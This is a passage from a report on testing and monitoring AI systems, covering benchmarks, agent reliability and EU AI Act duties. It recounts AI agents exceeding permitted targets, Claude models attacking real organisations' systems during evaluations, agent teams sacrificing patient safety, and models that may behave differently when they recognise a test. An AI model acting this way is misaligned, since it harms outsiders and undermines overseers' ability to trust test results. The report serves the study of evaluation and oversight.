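| Filters | Block some questions or answers | A filter for medical topics blocks questions about nurses |
| Model version | Determines which release of the model answers | The developer replaces the release that the supplier tested, without notice |
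| Conversation history | Passes earlier messages to the model | After 50 messages, the model confuses two applicants |

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much safeguards can matter. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested several versions of one OpenAI model before its release in November. Every version with the full production safeguards refused one set of dangerous requests, but an early version without the outer filters rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all even without those filters.

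SecureBio would have missed the weakness in the model if it had tested only the finished product, and would have overestimated the product's danger if it had tested only the version without filters. A buyer mainly needs the result for the product, but the result without filters shows what might happen if a filter failed.

A model's score also depends on the "scaffold", the software that gives the model its instructions, runs the tools it chooses and returns the results. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and limits on text length for a coding benchmark, and the models' scores rose significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. A supplier that rents a model and uses a poor scaffold may therefore get worse results than the model's published score.

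In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot to test whole applications. The pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisers concluded that the risks worth testing depend heavily on the application, and that suitable test data rarely exist in advance. They advised testers to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answers, and to use language models as judges only with care.

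The advice about internal steps would help the chatbot's supplier. If the search, the model and the filter each work 95% of the time, their failures are independent, and any failure spoils the answer, about 86% of answers will be good. Testing each step shows which one to fix. But the pilot's lessons are about how to test, so a buyer can't learn from them how often applications that pass later fail.

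### Why an average hides an unreliable agent

An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. A hiring agent might read applications, write to the best candidates and book their interviews.

Developers usually report the share of tasks an agent completes. The Princeton University researchers who criticised NIST's benchmark guidance objected that this hides how predictable the agent is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures to fill the gap. For the first, outcome consistency, testers run each task several times and calculate the share of successful runs, *p*. They then average this quantity over all the tasks:

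(2*p* − 1)²

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times. Agent A always completes six of the tasks and never completes the other four. Agent B completes every task three times out of five. Both have a 60% success rate, but if consistency on a task is measured as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on that task, A scores 1 on every task and B scores 0.04. An employer using A can do the four failed tasks by hand, but an employer using B has to check everything, because B has only about an 8% chance of completing a given task five times in a row.

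The measure needs to appear alongside accuracy, since an agent that fails every task also scores 1. Five runs is also a small sample. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt would average 0.2 on this formula rather than 0, because five attempts often give lopsided results by chance.

Rabanser and colleagues group their measures under four headings and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026:

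| Heading | What the researchers measured | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Outcomes varied in all models. Agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
| Robustness | How far accuracy falls when tools fail, data formats change or the request has different wording | Most models handled faults and new formats well, but many did worse after rewording |
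| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures | Confidence came closer to the average success rate. On one of two benchmarks, agents got no better at telling which tasks they had failed |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks set rules, and how serious the breaches are | Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach |

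The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and working with files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. They ran each task five times, reworded each request five ways, and gave tools a 20% chance of failing. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years. Overall reliability, which combined the first three headings, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers left safety out of that score because an average can hide a rare disaster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to attempt a task.

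Although the study covered 15 models, its evidence is limited. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the others, and they tried one scaffold per benchmark. Another language model judged the safety breaches. Developers have since released stronger models than any of the 15. An agent that never failed at an employer's own tasks would be perfectly consistent and need no separate test of reliability. Until agents get that good, two with the same success rate can need very different amounts of supervision.

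An employer needs a more reliable agent if nobody checks its work before it takes effect. If a recruiter reads every message before sending it, an agent that writes a good one 90% of the time may save work. If the agent sends the messages itself, one applicant in ten gets a bad one. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a supervised pilot to normal use. None of the AI testing standards described so far sets such a level for agents.

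### How a benchmark wears out

A benchmark can stop being useful even when evaluators run it correctly. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model gets a project's code and a description of a fault, and writes a patch to fix it. Software then checks the patch by running tests that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI released this version of SWE-bench in August 2024, after engineers removed problems they considered unfair. Developers widely used it to advertise new models.

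In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty grading as one of two reasons. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution; one, for example, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

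That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem would score about 84%, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9%. Progress beyond 84% would depend largely on guessing what the faulty tests required or having seen the answers.

The second reason was that answers had leaked, because the problems and their solutions are public. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem. OpenAI had also noticed that its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a detail from the project's later release notes.

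Leaks raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, so nobody can correct an old score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Keeping the questions secret, as NIST does in its AITE programme, prevents leaks but wouldn't have fixed the overly strict tests. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks.

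The tests can also be too lenient. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes a project accepts. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for three of the projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed the automated tests, even after METR allowed for how strict the reviewers were. Some patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written.

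To make that allowance, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divided the models' results by 0.68. If they accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score was 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the automated ones.

METR's results come from models released up to late 2025, which had one attempt at each problem and no feedback from reviewers. METR acknowledges that better instructions might fix many of the faults in style. The study is therefore poor evidence of what today's coding agents can do, but better evidence that code could pass this benchmark's tests without being good enough to use. A company that buys a coding agent should have its own maintainers review a sample of the agent's work.

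### When a model can tell it is in a test

Test results also become less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Developers look for this partly by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that someone may be evaluating it. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to the overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.)

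Counts of how often a model mentions being tested are hard to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests models for OpenAI and others, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned an evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of being tested, or might just mention it less. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks it safe to assume that future Astra models will always know they are being tested, unless OpenAI changes course. His claim goes further than the published evidence, but testers can't rule it out by reading what the models write.

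This uncertainty affects even very good results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models faced a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The newer model may well respect limits better, but it may also have recognised the test. A result of 0% also means little without the number of trials.

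Evidence from real use is the best check on whether test results hold. A developer can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour on ordinary work and make the tests resemble that work more closely. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating the work that OpenAI staff give to coding agents.

### A team can be less safe than its members

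Companies increasingly divide a task among several agents, but safety tests usually examine one agent at a time. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams, using five Claude models from Anthropic. Either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, had to build software that decides which patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

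The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but they couldn't do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average to at least $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

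Teams of agents sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. Their software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five points and one point for two less capable models. The gap for Mythos Preview is equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 sick patients.

The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't test a team on one task and assume the result holds for another, even with the same model.

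Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have long studied in human groups. Team members kept to their own part of the program and were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data or to fix a harmful result when they saw one. Across the models, single agents did 24 points better than teams. The difference fell to about 4 points once the researchers controlled for testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

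Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. A written safety specification from the manager raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32.

The study covers only Claude models, and the researchers treat the single agent's choice as correct. A hospital might prefer a different balance between cost and missed cases, but it would want to know that splitting the work among nine agents had changed that balance. Testing one agent wouldn't reveal the change. In the terms of ISO's testing specification, the team of agents needs its own integration and system tests.

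### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then searched its records of about 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It later found a fourth, from January.

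All four incidents took place in exercises from the same outside test builder. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. One model attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's. Another uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it.

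These were primarily failures of test conditions. The builder and Anthropic believed they were running a closed simulation, and the models had false information about where they were. In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, but Anthropic discovered what had happened only by reviewing old records, about seven months later in the January case.

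The set-up error doesn't fully excuse the models. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now thinks they read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. To check, it reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with changes that made the setting look more real. The model still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model originally stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

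Anthropic had not caught this before release because none of its tests combined mixed signs about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. It has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the setting was simulated, which it was, so the test can't show what they would do in a setting they had correctly identified as real.

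The models also ran without the safeguards used in released products, as is usual in such tests. Anthropic found that the filters in one released product would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often customers' agents will attack someone, though they are good evidence that testing can itself cause harm.

Closing the internet connection won't solve every case, because some tests need one. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In such tests, testers have to limit what the agent can reach and watch it as it works.

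### Which rules cover the test environment?

ISO's general software testing standards cover test environments. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2 includes a process for setting up and maintaining one, and 29119-3 includes a report on whether it is ready. If the test builder had listed "no internet access" as a requirement and tried to reach an outside website before each run, it would probably have found the error. But these standards are for ordinary software, and they give little help with containing an agent that looks for ways around obstacles.

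The newer guidance leaves much of this gap open. NIST's draft AI 800-2 mainly covers how to get valid benchmark scores, the international network's guide excludes agents, and ISO hasn't finished its part on red teaming. Anthropic has set its own requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without safeguards. A shared standard could require testers to check from inside the test environment that it is isolated, state which systems are in scope, give the agent a way to stop, and monitor it during the run.

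*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked both companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment and security since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what companies declare. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

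It is disputed whether the AI Act covers such tests. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption excludes them, as The Next Web reported in October in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions".

The companies can argue that they never planned a real-world test. The Act defines one as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a simulated environment, which fits a planned trial better than an accident. The Commission can argue that the models attacked real systems, whatever the testers intended. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the exception better, since outsiders need the same protection whether or not the test was planned. But if the companies' reading prevails, a developer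 could have fewer duties under the Act while its model is unreleased and the safeguards are off than after it starts selling a product with safeguards.

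## What do the standards require after release?

Anthropic had to search records of old test runs to find out that its models had entered real companies' systems. The AI Act requires such records for high-risk systems in ordinary use. Providers must also monitor how these systems perform, work out whether an update needs a new assessment, and report serious incidents. The standards meant to explain how to do this are mostly unfinished.

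### What a log has to record

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German engineering association, gives three purposes for these logs: spotting risks and significant changes to the system, supporting the provider's monitoring, and helping deployers oversee daily use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who checked the results.

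For other systems, the detail is meant to come from ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging. The draft has three groups of triggers for a log entry. Operational triggers include software errors, unusual inputs and users' requests, according to the contents list from DIN. The second group covers automated monitoring, which can trigger an entry when it detects model drift, unwanted bias or an input the system wasn't built for. The third covers interventions by people. VDE reports that the log entry for an error should include the error's severity, what the system did next and whether anyone was told. The draft doesn't impose a fixed format.

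A useful entry for the CV-screening tool would contain the time, the model version, the job, a reference to the CV, the score and the recruiter's decision. If a rejected applicant complained four months later, the supplier could run the same version on the same CV. Without the version number, the supplier might test a different version from the one that scored the application.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. In hiring, six months is too short for some purposes, because an employer may need a year to find out whether a new employee is good at the job, and the score could be gone by then. The ISO draft advises against storing logs for long unless regulation or law requires it, which protects applicants' privacy but makes this problem worse. The supplier could delete the CV and keep the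 score, the version and a reference number.

National standards bodies voted on the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that it had reached its final draft by June, but Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, went out for public enquiry on 28 May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, six months before the duties for hiring tools begin. Smith explains that the European standard will refer to the international standard for technical content and add the mapping to the AI Act. A supplier that follows only ISO/IEC 24970 will therefore not get a presumption of conformity.

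### The duty to monitor

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, known as post-market monitoring. Providers must actively collect and review performance data, from deployers or other sources, to check that each system still complies with the Act. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Each provider describes its approach in a plan, which forms part of the technical documentation.

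The Commission was supposed to write a template for these plans. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, removed that task so that providers could tailor monitoring to their organisations. A provider can therefore write a plan to track users and response times but not wrong rejections, and an authority would have to argue that the plan is inadequate.

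The duty's start date is also unclear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* gives 2 August 2026 as the date for AI in certain regulated products. The amendment postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 72 is in another chapter. But the first of those sections sets the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor until those rules apply.

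The most detailed official account of how to monitor comes from NIST, although it describes problems more than methods. For AI 800-4, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They divide monitoring into six categories, shown here with questions for the CV tool:

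| Category | Question about the CV tool | Difficulty that experts or papers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still find suitable applicants? | Reliable correct answers are scarce |
| Operational | Does every CV get a score on time? | Logs are scattered across separate systems |
| Human factors | Do recruiters rely on the scores too much? | Little research covers how people and AI systems influence each other |
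| Security | Do applicants hide keywords in their CVs? | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does the employer use it as the law and contract allow? | The rules are complex, and few organisations track breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Do many employers' copies reject the same people? | Measures of benefit to people are lacking |

Participants also complained that they had no standards for judging their monitoring, and that it was often unclear what to monitor. They asked what level of performance to use as a baseline and how far performance should fall before someone has to act.

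### Detecting drift

A supplier can check automatically whether the inputs have changed. One common statistic is the population stability index (PSI), which banks have long used to check credit scoring models. The supplier sorts applicants into groups and compares each group's share of the test data, *e*, with its share of recent applications, *a*:

PSI = sum over all groups of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

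The index is 0 if the shares are identical and rises as they move apart. Suppose the supplier groups applicants by years of experience:

| Experience | Test data (*e*) | Recent applications (*a*) | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 years | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(1.75) = 0.084 |
| 3–5 years | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 6–10 years | 30% | 20% | −0.10 × ln(0.67) = 0.041 |
| Over 10 years | 20% | 15% | −0.05 × ln(0.75) = 0.014 |
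| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.14 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 counts as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change and anything higher as a large one. These limits are the same for every sample size. If a supplier compares 100 recent applications with 1,000 old ones across ten groups, the PSI will average about 0.1 even when nothing has changed.

A PSI of 0.14 is a reason to test the tool on people with little experience. It doesn't show that accuracy has fallen, because the tool may work equally well for them.

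Accuracy can also fall while the PSI stays at 0. Suppose a warehouse replaces its forklifts with robots. The same kinds of people apply and get the same scores as before, but the tool still gives credit for forklift experience, which the job no longer needs. The number of suitable people among the 30 it selects might fall from 20 to 10. Specialists call this concept drift, which means that the inputs are the same but the right answers have changed. The PSI can also miss a change in how applicants' characteristics combine. If the supplier checks experience and language separately, it won't notice that the experienced applicants now mostly write in a different language.

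Detecting a fall in accuracy requires the correct answers. In hiring, these arrive late for the people who get the job and never for those the tool rejected. The problem also arises outside hiring. Rao and colleagues quote research that describes correct labels after release as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

An employer can estimate how many suitable people the tool rejects by having recruiters read a random sample of rejected applications. In the earlier test of 1,000 applications, the tool rejected 970 people, 20 of whom were suitable. Recruiters who read 100 of the rejected CVs would expect to find about two suitable people. If the tool rejected twice as many suitable people, they would expect to find about four, but chance could easily explain the difference. With 500 CVs, they would expect about 10 and 21, a much clearer difference, but the employer bought the tool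 to avoid that much reading.

### What organisations track

The available evidence on practice is thin and doesn't show how many organisations monitor their systems. In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) used compliance questionnaires on nine AI systems to test software that looks for gaps in compliance with the AI Act. Two experts had found 37 gaps in 41 questionnaire items, and seven of the nine systems had gaps in more than one area. Some developers had tested their systems thoroughly before release but didn't monitor them in use, and some logs were kept for less than six months. The nine systems were chosen to test the software and are too few to show how common such gaps are among companies in general.

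Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that the logistics company TVS tracked how much employees used its assistant, and could break the figures down by department, job title, individual user and type of question, but did not track whether the answers were right.

The experts at the NIST workshops called this tendency the "streetlight effect", in which people search where data is easy to get, and named it as a major obstacle to choosing good measures. Some monitoring also misses use that an organisation doesn't know about, such as when employees question AI services through their personal accounts.

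### The provider knows the model, the deployer sees the result

The supplier of a CV tool and the employer using it need each other's information to judge the tool properly. The supplier knows which model version is running and what data it learned from, while the employer knows whom it hired and how they performed in the job. If the supplier rents its language model, a third company holds part of the information. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that developers of such models don't know how people use them unless a deployer collects that information, by monitoring use or from its customers, and passes it on.

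Combining evidence from several employers can reveal faults that none of them would notice alone. If the tool wrongly rejects one nurse in 200 because it misreads a qualification, an employer with 40 nurse applicants has an 82% chance of seeing no such case. A supplier with 100 such customers would have about 20 cases to examine, provided the customers recognised and reported them.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider. An employer told only to "monitor performance" will probably send nothing useful. The provider could instead use the instructions to ask for the number of applicants, selections and later hires in each group every month.

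Law and contracts can limit what companies share. Logs may contain personal data that a company can't pass on without consent, and suppliers often promise business customers confidentiality. Some workshop participants also pointed out that companies have little incentive to disclose information that makes them look bad.

### When an update needs a new assessment

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider didn't plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count if the provider set them out in advance in its technical documentation.

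For the CV tool, the definition would probably work like this:

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The supplier corrects a spelling mistake on the results page | No, because compliance isn't affected |
| The supplier retrains the model every month, within limits it set in the original assessment | No, because it planned the change |
| The supplier switches to another language model without having planned to | Probably, if accuracy, bias or security could change enough to affect compliance |
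| The supplier starts selling the tool for choosing whom to dismiss | Yes, because the purpose is different |
| An employer retrains the tool on its own past decisions | Possibly, and if so, the employer takes on the provider's duties |

The third row is the hardest case, and a common one. A supplier can't know whether a new model affects compliance without testing it, so it has to do much of the assessment before it can decide whether an assessment is needed. If the company providing the language model replaces it without notice, the supplier may not know there is a decision to make. Providers of hiring tools assess their own products, so no outsider routinely checks the decision.

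Under the Digital Omnibus, a supplier that has lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the new duties apply can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, unless the design changes significantly. This spares suppliers from redoing old products, but it could also give them another reason to avoid significant design changes and keep an outdated model in service.

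The FDA handles planned updates to medical devices through "predetermined change control plans". In December 2022, Congress gave it the power to approve them, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices two years later. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application.

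For example, the manufacturer of an eye-screening device might plan to support new cameras. Its plan could require 2,000 photographs from each camera and a sensitivity of at least 87% on patients whose data wasn't used to develop the model. If an update reached only 84% sensitivity, the manufacturer couldn't release it under the plan.

The limit on how much an update can worsen performance has to be absolute or relative to the original device. If each update could be up to one percentage point worse than the previous version, ten updates could reduce sensitivity from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule. The AI Act's exception for planned changes resembles the American approach, but the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan in advance, while the supplier of a CV tool approves its own plan under the Act's internal control procedure.

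### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if the AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025).

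A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning about the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread breach or serious disruption of infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately.

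The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy among the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction. These are reportable only if they lead to one of the harms in the definition.

The 15-day reporting deadline is easier to apply to a crash than to hiring. Suppose an update makes the CV tool reject more women for three weeks. That may breach discrimination law, but each woman sees only her own rejection, and the pattern appears only when someone compares the results for women and men. A provider that doesn't make this comparison may never learn of the incident, so the 15 days may never begin, and its incident record can look clean because its monitoring is weak.

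Organisations also disagree about what an incident is. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares the definitions of two public databases. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and near misses, while AIAAIC requires the event to have become public. The AI Act's definition covers only events that led to harm. A robot that drops a heavy box next to a worker would belong in the AI Incident Database, but it wouldn't be a serious incident under the Act if nobody was hurt and nothing valuable was damaged.

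ISO/IEC 25870 is meant to give incident reports a common structure. It builds on the 29 criteria in the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. The working draft had grown to 36 data elements by a NIST workshop in May 2026, according to *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* by Garris, the project's editor. The elements cover the incident and its harm, the AI system, the analysis of what happened, and administrative details. The draft's definition of an incident includes near misses. Garris gives October 2027 as the target date.

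The standard will not specify which incidents to report, who should report them or to whom. Those decisions stay with governments, so the standard could make reports easier to compare without increasing their number. NIST's *AI Incident Management* outlines separate plans for guidance on responding to cyberattacks on AI and to harm from its misuse or malfunction.

A better form also won't help if people leave parts of it blank, and the FDA reports that Babic and colleagues examined often lacked basic details. A hospital that files a report may not know the model version, and the manufacturer may not know what happened to the patient. They would often have to work together to fill in the ISO draft's sections on the system and the harm. Participants in the NIST workshops observed that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so a wrongful rejection is much less likely than a car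 crash to appear in a public database.

### Can small employers afford it, and what happens to privacy?

Monitoring takes money and skilled staff, and a firm that hires ten people a year may have little of either. Several participants in the NIST workshops cited the cost of comprehensive monitoring, especially when people have to review the results. One warned that an organisation with too few AI experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident.

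The Act gives most of the work to providers, who can spread the cost over all their customers. A small employer mainly has to follow the instructions, keep logs and report problems. This works well if the supplier does the analysis and asks for a few simple figures, but not if the instructions leave that work to the employer. The Digital Omnibus extends a simplified way of meeting the quality management duty to all small and medium-sized businesses, but that duty applies to providers, so the change doesn't help an employer that only uses a tool.

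Privacy is harder to protect, since a thorough log of a CV tool records people's careers, and a chatbot's log may contain things users said in confidence. Removing names isn't always enough. According to research on AI agents that Rao and colleagues cite, the times and details of an agent's activities could identify its user.

Suppliers can reduce the intrusion by collecting totals. To calculate the PSI in the example above, the supplier needs only four counts from each employer and no CVs. Anthropic's monitoring tool Clio similarly reports patterns across many conversations, though its developers acknowledge that more privacy means less detail. Totals can show that applicants have changed, but someone still has to read individual CVs to find out why the tool rejected them.

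Checking for bias requires more sensitive information, such as applicants' ethnicity. Providers of high-risk systems may already use such data to detect and correct bias, and the Digital Omnibus extends this permission to deployers under the same strict conditions. An employer could therefore run the check itself and send the supplier only the selection rates. That would keep the sensitive data in one place, but a small employer would still have to collect it, protect it and persuade applicants to provide it.
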